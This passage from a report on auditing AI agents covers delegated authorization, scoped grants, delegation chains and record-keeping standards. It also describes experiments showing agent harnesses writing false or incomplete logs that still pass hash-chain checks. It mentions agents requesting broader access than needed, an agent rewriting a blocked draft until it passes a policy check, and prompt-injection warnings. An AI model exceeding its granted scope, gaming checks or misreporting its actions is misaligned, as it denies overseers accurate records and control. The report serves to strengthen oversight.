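The authorisation boundaries are the easiest of an agenda's four parts for other computers to enforce. The mail server can refuse a message that the agent has no permission to send, provided it can identify whose agent it is dealing with and check what that person has allowed. It does not have to interpret the research leader's values.

South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, call this "authenticated delegation". It allows third parties to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for its actions. They point out that this can be much like giving a calendar app access to someone's calendar, though an agent's greater freedom calls for more care.

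Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how to do this with existing tools. They wrote it as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft relies mainly on OAuth, a widely used system for giving software limited access to an account without handing over the password. When a person delegates to an agent, the steps are as follows:

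1. The agent sends her to an authorization server, usually in a web browser.
2. She signs in there and approves the access that the agent has requested.
3. The server gives the agent a one-time code.
4. The agent proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token, a digital pass that identifies the agent, the person, the service it is for and the permitted scope.
5. The agent presents the token to the mail service, which checks it before doing anything.

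The draft also forbids giving the language model access to these credentials, because a malicious document could trick the model into revealing them. The surrounding software keeps them instead.

An IETF working group adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it in September 2026 with its own version, *AI Identity Management System*. Both are works in progress and create no legal duties.

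### Why a confirmation is not a grant

Kasselman and colleagues argue that a confirmation in the agent's own chat window is not enough to authorise an action. They say the agent should turn that confirmation into a grant, for example by having the authorization server send a request to the person's phone, where she can approve or refuse outside the agent's interface. They admit that the existing protocol for this is not well suited to an agent that needs an answer mid-task.

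*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm's policy requires a person to approve a grant before its agent emails any attachment to an outside address. One email complied with the policy. The authorization server recorded that a user named Alvarez approved the recipient and the attachment, and the mail gateway delivered that file to that address four seconds later. Another email went to a press address after Alvarez's account had confirmed it in the chat window, but the authorization server had no record of a grant for it. If the server's records are complete, that email broke the policy.

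Zhao notes that, despite this finding, Alvarez may still have intended to send the second email. If Alvarez read it and clicked "yes", the click may matter a good deal to whether Alvarez is to blame, even though it gave the agent no authority under the policy. A grant doesn't prove human approval, because OAuth also lets an agent obtain access in its own name, so the policy in Zhao's case does not count such grants.

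A grant can also be too broad to be of much use. If it only permits the agent to send email, the agent can send any file to anyone without exceeding it. Zhao therefore wants a grant to specify the arguments that determine an action's effect, which here are the recipient and a "hash" of the attachment. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. If the agent replaces the contract that Alvarez approved with a customer list, the hashes no longer match.

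This protection covers only the arguments that the grant names. If the grant doesn't name the email's body, an agent could paste the customer list there and attach the approved contract unchanged. People can't tell from a hash which file it stands for, so the approval screen has to display the file. More precise grants also mean more requests, and people who approve requests all day pay less attention to each one. Zhao's policy reduces the number of requests by letting one grant list several documents for the same recipient, so a person approves the batch once.

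Payment systems have similar rules. *Provable Authority* (2026) reports that Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses a hash to tie a user's signed permission to the contents of a transaction. The paper's own protocol also checks each payment against an overall limit. Suppose the limit is €800 and two agents each try to spend €500. If both check the balance before either has paid, each check will show enough money, and together they can spend €1,000. The paper's protocol prevents this by reserving the amount before it issues a single-use pass.

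Limits on totals catch some harms that no single action causes. The research leader could allow the agent to send out an unpublished manuscript at most twice. It is harder to set such a limit for student supervision. She could cap how many times the agent turns students down, but it might stay under the cap by offering each student five minutes.

### When an agent delegates again

Suppose a research leader tells her secretary agent to arrange a trip to a conference in Lisbon. That agent passes the job to a travel company's agent, which uses a booking tool that charges her university through a payment service. At each step, the authority she gave could be used or passed on in ways she didn't intend.

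Her request is in ordinary language, so someone or something must turn it into permissions. She might mean that the agent may read her calendar for June and spend up to €800, but a model could request access to her whole mailbox in case it contains travel preferences. Kasselman and colleagues expect this translation to happen before the agent requests access, but their draft does not cover how to do it. If the translation is wrong, the rest of the chain can work correctly and still pass on the wrong permissions.

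The secretary agent might also hand its own token to the travel agent. The travel agent could then do whatever the token allows, and the services it used might record its actions as the secretary agent's. Kasselman and colleagues warn against a similar shortcut, in which a tool forwards the token it received to another service. They recommend exchanging it for a new token made for that service. If two organisations have separate authorization servers, the agent can exchange its token for a signed statement that the other organisation's server accepts, but only if the servers have a basis for trusting each other.

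Each new pass should allow no more than the one before it:

research leader's permissions ⊇ secretary agent's ⊇ travel agent's ⊇ booking tool's

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes credentials that cryptographically prevent an agent from passing on more authority than it received. It also notes that a model may still choose the scope. If a chain starts with access to the whole mailbox, every step can narrow that access and the travel agent can still end up with far more than it needs.

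Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. If one agent can read medical appointments to find a free week and another can write to hotels, medical details could end up in a message to a hotel. The survey mentions the Bounded Agents system, which keeps a history of the session and blocks forbidden combinations of actions. Someone must still decide which combinations to forbid, and a check confined to one company's session may miss actions taken at another.

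If the travel agent obtains access in its own name, the payment service may receive only the identity of the travel company's agent, not that of the research leader it is acting for. Every step of the transaction can then be valid even though nobody can trace the charge to her instruction. Kasselman and colleagues want a token to identify both the agent and the person it acts for, but each service must preserve that link when it passes the work on.

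Withdrawing authority is complicated for similar reasons. If she cancels the trip, the travel agent should lose its permission to act for her but not for its other clients. According to the survey, a system called VERA treats delegation as a graph and removes only the cancelled link, so a shared agent keeps its access as long as another valid path leads to it. Kasselman and colleagues favour passes that expire quickly and require services to stop using cached permissions after a cancellation. But neither measure can recover the money for a non-refundable fare the agent has already bought.

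Even a delegation chain with no technical faults passes on permissions without the reasons for them. The travel agent is told that it may spend €800, but not that the research leader promised to be back for a student's examination. If it books a later flight, every token may be valid and every purchase within its limit, even though students come first in her agenda. The secretary agent could pass that priority on with the job, but the travel agent would then have to interpret it. Neither Baum and colleagues nor Zhao works out responsibility across such chains, so methods for limiting what a sub-agent can do are further advanced than any account of who is responsible when it stays within those limits and still causes harm.

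### How Singapore divides the duties

Governments have begun to tell organisations how to divide these duties. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. The country's Ministry of Digital Development and Information described it in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. The authority updated the framework on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assessing and limiting risks beforehand, making humans meaningfully accountable, implementing technical controls, and enabling end users to be responsible.

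The framework mainly addresses deployers. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that it applies to any organisation deploying agents in Singapore, whether it builds them or gets them from someone else. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A firm that buys an email agent therefore does not transfer its accountability to the developer. A developer that deploys its own agents also has the deployer's duties, while one that only sells them may be affected mostly through its customers' demands.

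Users also have a role, but the word "enabling" suggests that the organisation must act first. An employee can hardly take responsibility for an agent's email if nobody has told her which files the agent can read. This resembles the requirement that an overseer's responsibility match her ability and authority.

As Baum and colleagues read the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and the deployer must assign competent people to do so. A deployer that substantially modifies a system can take on the provider's duties, and it is not yet clear whether writing a detailed agenda could count as a substantial modification. If it did, deployers might have a reason to keep their agendas vague.

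Dividing duties among developers, deployers and users works best when there is one of each. When the secretary agent hands the trip booking to the travel company's agent, the university and the travel company are both deployers, and the research leader is a user of an agent she may not know exists. The two organisations could agree by contract who must check the booking and who must keep the evidence, but they would have to do so before their agents start dealing with each other.

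## What a record has to contain

An agreement to keep the evidence is of little use unless it specifies what the evidence must include. No settled list exists for AI agents, but drug makers, archivists and financial auditors have long applied criteria to other kinds of records.

### Criteria from medicine, archives and auditing

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) inspects laboratories, clinical trials and factories, and has to rely heavily on records of work it did not watch. The MHRA's *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018) sums up its criteria for records in the acronym ALCOA. The last column applies these criteria to an email agent.

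| Records should be | This guards against | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable to a person | Doubt about who acted | Two employees approve drafts from one shared account |
| Legible and permanent | Evidence that nobody can read when they need it | The harness overwrites its log every week |
| Contemporaneous | Accounts written from memory or to fit the outcome | An employee notes at five o'clock that she checked every draft that day |
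| Original, or a verified copy | Summaries that leave out important details | The firm keeps the agent's summary of a run and deletes the log |
| Accurate | Mistakes | The log lists the address the agent was given, not the one it wrote to |

Regulators later added "complete, consistent, enduring and available". The MHRA's expectations are the same under either list.

A record also needs enough context to interpret each entry. In the MHRA guidance's example, the number 3.5 is meaningless without data showing that it refers to 3.5 mg of sodium chloride from batch 1234, and that J Smith recorded it on a particular day. The word "approved" is also meaningless if nothing identifies what the person approved. The MHRA also wants repeated analyses to be visible, because a laboratory could adjust its settings until a sample gives the desired result and then report only the last run. An email agent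 that rewrites a blocked draft until it passes the policy check creates the same problem, so its record should include the failed attempts.

ISO 15489, the international standard for managing records, calls for records to have authenticity, reliability, integrity and usability. An authentic record comes from the person and time it appears to come from. A reliable one gives a full and accurate account of the event. Integrity means the record is whole and unaltered, and usability means people can find and understand it. A record can meet some of these criteria and fail others. If the employee's note about checking every draft is false, it is not reliable, even though it is authentic and may stay unaltered.

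Financial auditors distinguish occurrence from completeness. As Zhao explains, occurrence means that the recorded events happened, and completeness means that every event was recorded. An auditor can test occurrence by picking a log entry and looking for the email it describes. To test completeness, the auditor must start with outside evidence, such as a delivery receipt, and look for the matching log entry. Even if every entry in a log meets all five ALCOA criteria, the log could still be missing the entry that matters. Whether a log is true and complete depends largely on who wrote it.

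These criteria give little guidance on which events to record. The MHRA asks for whatever is relevant to reconstructing the activity and leaves organisations to justify the level of detail. The maker of an agent's harness needs a more specific list, because the software can log only what it has been programmed to log.

### The five parts of an audit verdict

Nian and colleagues derive such a list by working backwards from the verdict an auditor wants to reach. They write it as

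V = (s, c, ν, r, σ),

where s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it happened, ν is whether it complied with a stated policy, r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is whatever protects the record from tampering. Each part of the verdict depends on a different property of the system, which they call a dimension.

| Part | Dimension | Auditor's question | Main measure |
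|---|---|---|---|
| s | Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record |
| c | Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the record covers |
| ν | Policy checkability | Can we decide whether it complied? | Share of rules that the record is enough to decide |
| r | Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a full chain of responsibility |
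| σ | Evidence integrity | Can we trust the evidence? | Four-level scale, from no protection to signed entries |

The relevant actions include tool calls, database queries, approvals and handovers to other agents, but not everything that happens inside the model. Nian and colleagues argue that all five dimensions are necessary because each can fail while the others hold. For example, a log may describe every action in detail but be useless as evidence because anyone could have edited it.

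Here, "responsible" covers only the chain from whatever carried out the action back to the person who set the task. In the email case, that might include the mail tool, the agent and the employee, but not the administrator who gave access to the customer database or the manager who set a target of two hundred drafts a day. A system could get a full score for attribution even if its record omits the people most to blame.

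### Scoring a small log

Suppose one run of the email agent has four relevant actions, and an auditor needs four fields to reconstruct each of them.

| Action | Fields needed | Fields in the log |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads a customer record | Account, time, query, data returned | Account, time |
| The agent tries to send a draft, but a policy check blocks it | Account, time, recipient, text | None |
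| The employee approves a second draft | Account, time, decision, text approved | Account, time, decision |
| The agent sends the second draft | Account, time, recipient, text | Account, time, recipient |

The log includes three of the four actions, so action coverage is 3/4 = 0.75. A second measure, record fidelity, is the average share of the necessary fields that survive for the actions in the log:

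(2/4 + 3/4 + 3/4) / 3 ≈ 0.67.

Neither measure is enough by itself. If the harness stopped logging database reads, fidelity would rise to 0.75, because the worst entry would no longer count, while coverage would fall to 0.5.

Now suppose the firm has four rules for the agent:

- an approval must come before each email;
- the agent may write only to existing customers;
- the text it sends must match the text the employee approved;
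- it may not read bank details.

A reviewer can decide the first rule from the times, and the second from the recipient's address and a customer list. The third rule requires two texts and the fourth requires the database query, but the log contains none of these. The log is therefore sufficient for two of the four rules, a score of 0.5.

If the harness never saves the approved text, no number of log entries can show whether the agent followed the third rule for any given email. Nian and colleagues call a rule undecidable if a field it requires is missing from every entry that could help to decide it. They treat "undecidable" as a third outcome, separate from "comply" and "violate", because a gap in the log is not evidence that the agent broke the rule.

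Their statement is slightly too strong for rules with several parts. Suppose a rule requires both that the recipient is a customer and that the text matches the approved draft. If the recipient is not a customer, the agent broke the rule whatever the text was. So a record with a missing field can't show that the agent complied with such a rule, but it can sometimes show that the agent broke it.

The log also leaves out two of the run's five phases (reading, a blocked attempt, rewriting, approval and sending). An auditor who sees no sign of a blocked attempt cannot tell whether none happened or one happened and nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues suggest that fixing this may require explicit markers at the start and end of each phase.

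Under one definition, a run is auditable if its scores reach thresholds that suit the deployment, but the definition doesn't include a method for choosing them. An average can also hide the gap that matters most. A log that records 999 of 1,000 actions has a coverage of 0.999, even if the missing action is the export of the customer table.

The framework also covers only rules that software can check mechanically. The recipient's original complaint was that the email disclosed information it should not have, and assessing that complaint requires judging what the text reveals. A person could make that judgement if the log had kept the text.

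### Evidence for the framework

Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of results, all from tools they built. One of these, a code scanner, reported 617 security findings in six prominent open-source agent projects, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, an agent's tool accepted unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues argue that systems with such basic flaws are unlikely to meet the stricter demands of an audit. But a tool that accepts unchecked input can still log every call in full, so security flaws are only indirect evidence of poor records. Raw counts can also mislead. When a later version of the scanner examined OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automated sorting classified 615 of the 680 findings as likely false alarms.

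Another tool, Aegis, intercepts an agent's calls before they run. It allows each call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide on, and keeps a signed record. In 1,000 consecutive calls it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, negligible beside the one to thirty seconds a model typically takes to respond. This is good evidence that detailed logging need not slow an agent down, but it comes from one tool, and the delay excludes the time a person takes to decide on a held call. Aegis blocked all 48 prepared attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It reliably records only the immediate caller, not the whole delegation chain.

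When logs are missing, an auditor may still be able to identify which agent wrote a text. One method plants a faint statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words, which an auditor with the right key can detect later. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, it scored only 22% to 24% on a measure of agent-level attribution, although the methods they compared it with scored 4% at most. The firm also has to plant the pattern before anything goes wrong. Knowing which agent wrote a paragraph does not tell an auditor who approved it, and Nian and colleagues accept that the method cannot show whether anyone followed the rules.

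The results suggest that parts of the framework are feasible, but they do not yet include a complete audit of a deployed system. They therefore do not show that auditors reach correct verdicts when a system scores well on all five dimensions.

### What to record about a human decision

The framework treats an approval as one action among many. An approver's blame depends on how much control she had and what she knew, so the entry for her decision needs fields that the entry for a database query does not. *ANASSA* (2026), a proposed design for AI agents that do spatial analysis, lists the approver's identity and role, the time, the decision, any modification, the evidence viewed and the version of the plan she authorised. It makes sense to also record what she had the power to do.

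| Field | What the entry should hold | Condition it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Her own account and her role | Both, since it establishes whose control and knowledge are in question |
| Authority | What she could refuse, change or stop, and what access her approval gives the agent | Control |
| Information shown | The contents of the screen, including warnings, and the files she opened | Knowledge |
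| Decision | The option she chose, the alternatives, and the exact action it covers | Both |
| Time | When the request appeared, when she answered and when the agent acted | Both, since she needs time to read and time to intervene |
| Changes made | The original, the edited version and her reason | Both |

An entry in the decision field can easily be too vague. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that a log entry such as "Alice approved" does not identify which item, sequence of steps or policy version her approval covered. It proposes storing these details with the approval and checking them against the pending action before the software carries it out. The MHRA requires an electronic signature to show the signer's name and title, the date, and the meaning of the signature, such as "verified" or "approved". An employee who clicks "approve" may mean that she has checked the attachment, or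 only that she has no objection to the wording.

An investigator needs to know both what the employee could have stopped and what she allowed the agent to do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a prompt such as "allow this action?" does not show people what authority they are giving the agent. A programmer who approves an installation script may not realise that it will run with her own access to the customer database. Sharma and Shah (2026) note in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* that audit logs can also omit this information, listing calls without recording which authority permitted them.

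Software can record what it displayed and which files the approver opened, but not what she took in. A warning may also exist in the system without reaching her. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes a case in which a security agent detects a possible prompt injection, a hidden instruction meant to hijack an agent. The record of the decision preserves that warning and any dissenting views. To judge what the approver knew, an investigator would also have to establish whether the warning appeared on her screen. The paper claims only that a signed approval is evidence that an approval was recorded, and that it protects that record against later denial or alteration.

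Recorded times can be misleading when one click covers several decisions. The MHRA advises against combining several operations into a single transaction, because some systems record the user's name and the time only when the user saves. If an employee reviews twelve drafts and approves them together, a log of only the final click has one time for all twelve decisions. If the log also recorded when the employee opened each draft, an investigator could roughly estimate how long each review took.

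The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes a format for recording a reviewer's changes. Each record contains the original, the result, the differences between them, the reviewer's identity, her reason and the time. It also marks whether she refined the agent's decision or replaced it. If an agent drafts a letter refusing a refund and an employee corrects the spelling, the refusal is still largely the agent's work, but if she rewrites the letter to grant the refund, the decision is hers. An edit is also better evidence of attention than a click to approve, because she must have looked at the passage she changed, though it does not show that she read the rest.

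### What investigators and auditors accept

Little published interview research seems to examine which records auditors, investigators or developers would accept as sufficient for an AI agent. The proposals above come mostly from researchers and system designers, and nobody appears to have tested whether the proposed record fields help investigators reach better conclusions. At the workshop that Jenkins and colleagues describe, experts discussed challenges and research directions but did not judge particular records.

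Medicines inspectors have more experience. The MHRA's *Guidance on GxP data integrity* says the rules respond to fundamental failures that inspectors had found, many of which led to regulatory action. The MHRA's *Good manufacturing practice (GMP) data integrity* (2015) says weaknesses extended beyond laboratories and computer systems, despite prominent cases of falsified laboratory data. These findings show what inspectors reject in one industry. For AI agents, researchers could give several investigators records of the same incident with different fields missing, and check which gaps make them disagree or reach the wrong verdict.

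### Privacy and readability

The fields most useful for judging an overseer are also the most intrusive. To preserve what the employee saw, the firm has to keep a copy of the draft, which may contain the data that should not have leaked. That data could then leak from the log as well. Recording which files she opened, and for how long, also means monitoring her closely at work.

Jenkins and colleagues describe a paradox in which the mechanisms that make errors traceable can themselves be a form of surveillance. For example, a medical agent that could make a catastrophic mistake must be auditable, but its audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. They do not think engineering alone can resolve the conflict, since someone has to decide how much privacy to give up for how much accountability. They suggest measures such as giving each role access to different parts of the record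 and keeping routine data for less time than evidence of an incident. They would judge these measures by whether regulators, courts and affected people can answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal data.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes access by role in more detail. An auditor would see policy versions, the scope of the agent's credentials, the versions of the model and harness, and any overrides. An affected person would see only the action that involved them, its claimed basis, the provider responsible, and how to seek a remedy. A customer whose data leaked could learn what happened without reading other customers' emails.

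How much the firm can leave out depends on what an auditor or investigator needs to find out. To check that the agent sent the text the employee approved, an auditor can compare the hashes of the two texts without reading either one. But to judge whether she should have noticed the bank details, an investigator needs the text itself. The firm has to choose what to keep before it knows which question someone will ask. It could keep the full text under restricted access for some months and only the hash after that, but then nobody could fully investigate a leak that came to light later. Nian and colleagues list redaction and encryption among the possible remedies but do not establish which preserve enough detail for an audit.

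A full log can also be too long to read. A log with a hundred thousand entries and no missing fields has perfect fidelity, but a reader may still be unable to find the entry that matters. Nian and colleagues therefore seem wrong to say that record fidelity largely captures how interpretable a log is. The problem is more serious for live oversight than for investigations, because an overseer may have a few minutes and no particular question in mind, while an investigator can search for one customer's name, as long as the harness stores names in a consistent form.

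The MHRA does not expect reviewers to examine every log-in or keystroke. They can use an exception report, a validated search for predefined kinds of abnormal data. This works for problems someone has foreseen, but it would probably miss the secretary agent that turned away students one by one, because each refusal was normal. Software could instead select the entries that deserve attention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for identifying the consequential decisions in a coding agent's work that its user should verify. Some of its test cases involve substitutions that silently change what the code does.

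Any selection or summary adds another step that can go wrong. The MHRA warns that summary reports may leave out critical supporting data, so the full log has to remain available to anyone who doubts the summary. *When Agents Act Unwatched* adds that a summary that labels something "verified" should identify who or what checked it, on what evidence, and how independent the checker was of the agent. Otherwise the reader may be relying on the agent's assessment of its own work.

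## Who wrote the record and what it can prove

A full log can have the same weakness as an agent's summary, because the harness usually writes it, and the party whose conduct is in question controls the harness. If the log shows that an employee approved an email before it went out, the firm is vouching for itself. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls a record "hearsay" when only its writer supports it.

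The courtroom comparison is loose, because an entry that counts against its writer can be quite credible. A log showing that the agent sent a forbidden email is good evidence that it did, since the firm had little reason to invent the entry. The same log is much weaker evidence that the agent sent no other forbidden emails.

A record can also mislead without containing anything false. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. If a model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects its entire response and prompts it to try again with just one, but the log omits this exchange. In one set of 28 SWE-agent runs, Dai and colleagues found that 19 records lacked tool calls the model had made, for this reason or a similar one, though the records looked complete and orderly. A court's presumption that the computer was working correctly would not help here, because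 the software was doing what its programmers had written it to do.

### What hash chains and signatures establish

Firms often offer a "tamper-evident" log as the remedy. Its usual basis is a hash chain, in which each entry carries a hash computed from its own content and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If someone changes the 40th of 100 entries, its hash changes, and so do the 60 after it. An auditor who recomputes the chain will see the mismatch. But someone who controls the whole log can also recompute the chain and hand over a version that verifies. To prevent this, an outside party has to hold a recent hash, called a checkpoint. A digital signature adds evidence that the holder of a particular key vouched for an entry.

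These tools protect a record's integrity, which is useful against a firm that learns of a leak and wants to alter earlier entries in its log. They do not show that the record is complete, because an event that the harness never recorded has no hash to check, or that its contents are true. Dai and colleagues made one harness write false records during 28 runs, and the harness's own hash chain passed verification every time.

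A valid signature can cover a partial observation. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites a verification company that monitored 3,413 public addresses and had to exclude 82 because its readings might have been incomplete. In 74 of them, the reading stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the maximum its software was set to accept. A hash of such a reading is correct, but it is evidence only about the part the software read. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to show whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what it left out and why.

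Few harnesses offer even a hash chain. Dai and colleagues used a language model to examine the code of sixteen open-source agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and three kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum that the software computes itself. The model had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that met the standard. Human annotators checked only the verdicts on other properties, where they agreed with the model slightly less often than the researchers had required, so the finding depends on models reading code correctly. It also doesn't cover closed products such as Claude Code.

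### What readers can tell from a record

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could still spot a false record. They had five harnesses carry out fourteen programming tasks twice each, for a total of 140 primary runs, all using Claude Sonnet 5. Eight tasks re-created failures from real production incidents in small programs with synthetic data, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The researchers later repeated the tasks with models from two other companies.

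The readers were three models and a panel of human volunteers. Each model received the harness's record of one run, plus the output of the failing test before the run and the final code change, neither of which the harness had written. The model had to say what steps the agent took, what software fault the agent was working on, whether the agent fixed it, and whether anyone had altered the record. It also had to quote the passages it relied on and say whether each was corroborated, meaning based on something other than the agent's own words. A mechanical rule then found each quoted passage and labelled it with the name of its author.

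| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence it called corroborated | Evidence the rule found corroborated | Altered records it flagged | Unaltered records it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 runs | not measured | not measured | 37% | 10% |

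The records were informative, since no model named the fault in more than 17% of runs from the final code alone. However, all three models overrated their evidence, by 18 to 55 percentage points. The rule was also generous, because it counted a tool's output as corroborated even though the harness had filed it. Only 16% to 22% of the passages came from material the harness had not written. That share was bound to be small because the readers had only two such items, but the design did not make them misjudge the rest.

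Naming the fault is also easier than the task most investigators face, because the failing test and the final code already partly reveal the bug the agent was working on. Given only the test and the code, with no record, Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 64% of runs. An investigator who wants to know whether an employee saw a warning may have no comparable evidence to start from.

None of the readers was reliable at spotting altered records. Gemini flagged most of them, but it also flagged two in five of the unaltered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 raised far fewer false alarms but missed half of the altered records. If one record in ten were altered, Claude would correctly flag about 49 of every 1,000 records and wrongly flag about 47, so nearly half of its warnings would be false. On the human panel, three volunteers judged each record and the majority decided. The volunteers were acquaintances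 of the researchers, and professional auditors might do better.

Omissions were especially hard to notice. In a separate test, the researchers asked two of the models whether a record was a faithful account of its run. Claude Sonnet 5 doubted 7 of 14 records that lacked a reply from the agent, but also 5 of 13 honest ones, and DeepSeek doubted the honest ones more often. Claude Sonnet 5 caught the false statement in all 14 records that contained one. When asked only what happened in those runs, it had quoted the statement every time as the agent's own report. An investigator should therefore ask separately whether a record is faithful, though this helps much less with omissions.

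### Adding a second writer

A reader has no second account to compare with the record. A harness has to call a model and act on its surroundings, so Dai and colleagues kept a ledger at those two points, outside the harness's control. The ledger held every message to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed. Software then compared the two accounts. Ledger entries missing from the record were omissions, and anything in the record with no match in the ledger had been invented or changed.

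The best test of this method used 84 runs of GPT-5.5 on three harnesses. The researchers fixed all the comparison rules before these records existed. The method detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It also found gaps in some of the unaltered records, where SWE-agent itself had dropped tool calls.

The method exempts text that a harness legitimately writes itself, and its false alarms depended heavily on whether the researchers chose those exemptions before seeing the records. On an earlier set of 115 altered records, it detected 109. With only the exemptions named in advance, it flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. After the researchers saw those records and added exemptions, it flagged one. A firm that adopts the method for a new harness is likely to see some false alarms at first.

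The benefit came from the mechanical comparison. Giving the model readers the ledger along with the record did not help them name the fault, and it barely changed the share of their evidence that was corroborated.

The ledger also needs protection from whoever runs it, because a firm that keeps both the harness's log and the ledger could rewrite both. The company that supplies the model has its own copy of each call, and for all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs that copy matched the ledger exactly. An investigator could use the supplier's copy to check the firm's records, provided the supplier still has the data and agrees to release it. That check would not expose a harness that gives the model the same false information it writes in its log, because it would appear in every copy of the conversation. In an experiment with such a harness, the part of the ledger that monitored running programs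 revealed the false information in all 11 cases, because it had recorded that the tests failed.

These results come from programming tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, on a system run entirely by one research team. They also do not cover human approval, because the researchers answered in advance every confirmation request that a person would normally handle. A ledger of model calls and file changes would not record whether an employee clicked "approve" or what was on her screen, so approvals need a second, separate recorder.

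When an agent's action reaches another organisation, that organisation could write the record. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that each service an agent calls should sign a receipt of the interaction and publish it, encrypted, in a public log. The agent's owner can then reconstruct the run from receipts that the agent could not have forged. For the leaked email, the mail service's receipt would be evidence of what left the firm and when. But only the owner can decrypt the receipts, so an outside investigator would presumably need the owner's cooperation.

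### Checking a claim about many actions

Firms usually make claims about everything an agent does, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao argues that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies:

- the policy, including its version;
- the scope, meaning which actions and which period it covers;
- the records that would settle it, and who writes each of them;
- the decision rule for reaching a verdict.

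The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. Financial auditors similarly agree on criteria and evidence before they accept an engagement. This stops a firm from choosing a convenient definition of "approves" after it has seen the logs.

Zhao applies this to the firm where Alvarez approved a grant for one email but confirmed another only in the chat window. In its rewritten statement, the firm claims that every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm in March complied with version 3 of policy P-7, which requires such a grant. The agent writes its own log, the authorization server records grants, and the mail gateway records deliveries.

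The verdict can be that the records support the claim, contradict it, or leave it undecidable. Zhao considers the claim under five states of the evidence.

| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step but let it write to any address | The claim is undecidable, because settings do not show what the agent sent |
| B | Three matching records of one email: the agent's entry, an approved grant and a delivery | This email complied, but the others still need checking |
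| C | An email to a press address, confirmed in the agent's chat window, with no grant in a complete server log | This email broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
| D | An email whose log entry names no grant, and a server log for that hour that the firm lost while moving its data | Undecidable for this email |
| E | A signed agent log that verifies and lists three emails, and a gateway log that shows four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

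In state D, nobody can produce a grant for the email, but the grant may have been in the lost log. Zhao would report the loss as a failure of record-keeping and leave open whether the email broke the policy. This correctly reflects what the evidence shows, but it also means that a firm could avoid an adverse verdict by losing its logs, unless somebody penalizes the loss itself.

State E shows that a log's integrity does not prove its completeness. Every entry in the agent's log is authentic, but the log lists three emails and the gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that it did not log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each message, the auditor could tell whether the agent sent the fourth.

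State C is enough to contradict the claim for the whole of March, whatever happened to the other emails. Supporting the claim takes much more, for the following reasons:

1. The claim concerns every email in its scope, so one email that broke the policy makes it false.
2. To establish that violation, the auditor needs proof that the agent sent the email and a complete grant log with no grant for it. Missing records about other emails make no difference.
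3. To support the claim, the auditor has to rule out a violation anywhere in the month.
4. Suppose the agent's log lists 40 emails, each with a valid grant. The log would look exactly the same if the agent had sent a 41st email without a grant and left it out.
5. The auditor therefore can't use that log alone to tell a month in which the claim is true from one in which it is false.
6. She needs a record that would have included the 41st email, such as the log of a gateway that no external email can bypass.

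Signing the agent's log does not change the argument, because the 40 entries would have valid signatures in either case. Zhao proves these points under the stated assumptions that independent writers are accurate and that the audited party may leave out an action but never records one that did not happen. The false records in the experiment by Dai and colleagues show that the second assumption can fail. Such a failure matters little for an email that the gateway also recorded, but more for an action that only the agent logged.

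Zhao invented this case as a teaching example, without running an agent, and has not tested the method. Researchers could test it by planting known violations in a full set of records, removing some records, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict, including "undecidable". Until someone does this, we will not know how long the method takes or how often auditors would misapply it.

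Even a supported claim may be narrower than the public statement it came from. The March claim excludes emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover a batch of documents. A customer who reads that "a person approves every external email" would probably expect more. The firm should therefore publish the narrower claim alongside the verdict.

### A model's stated reasoning

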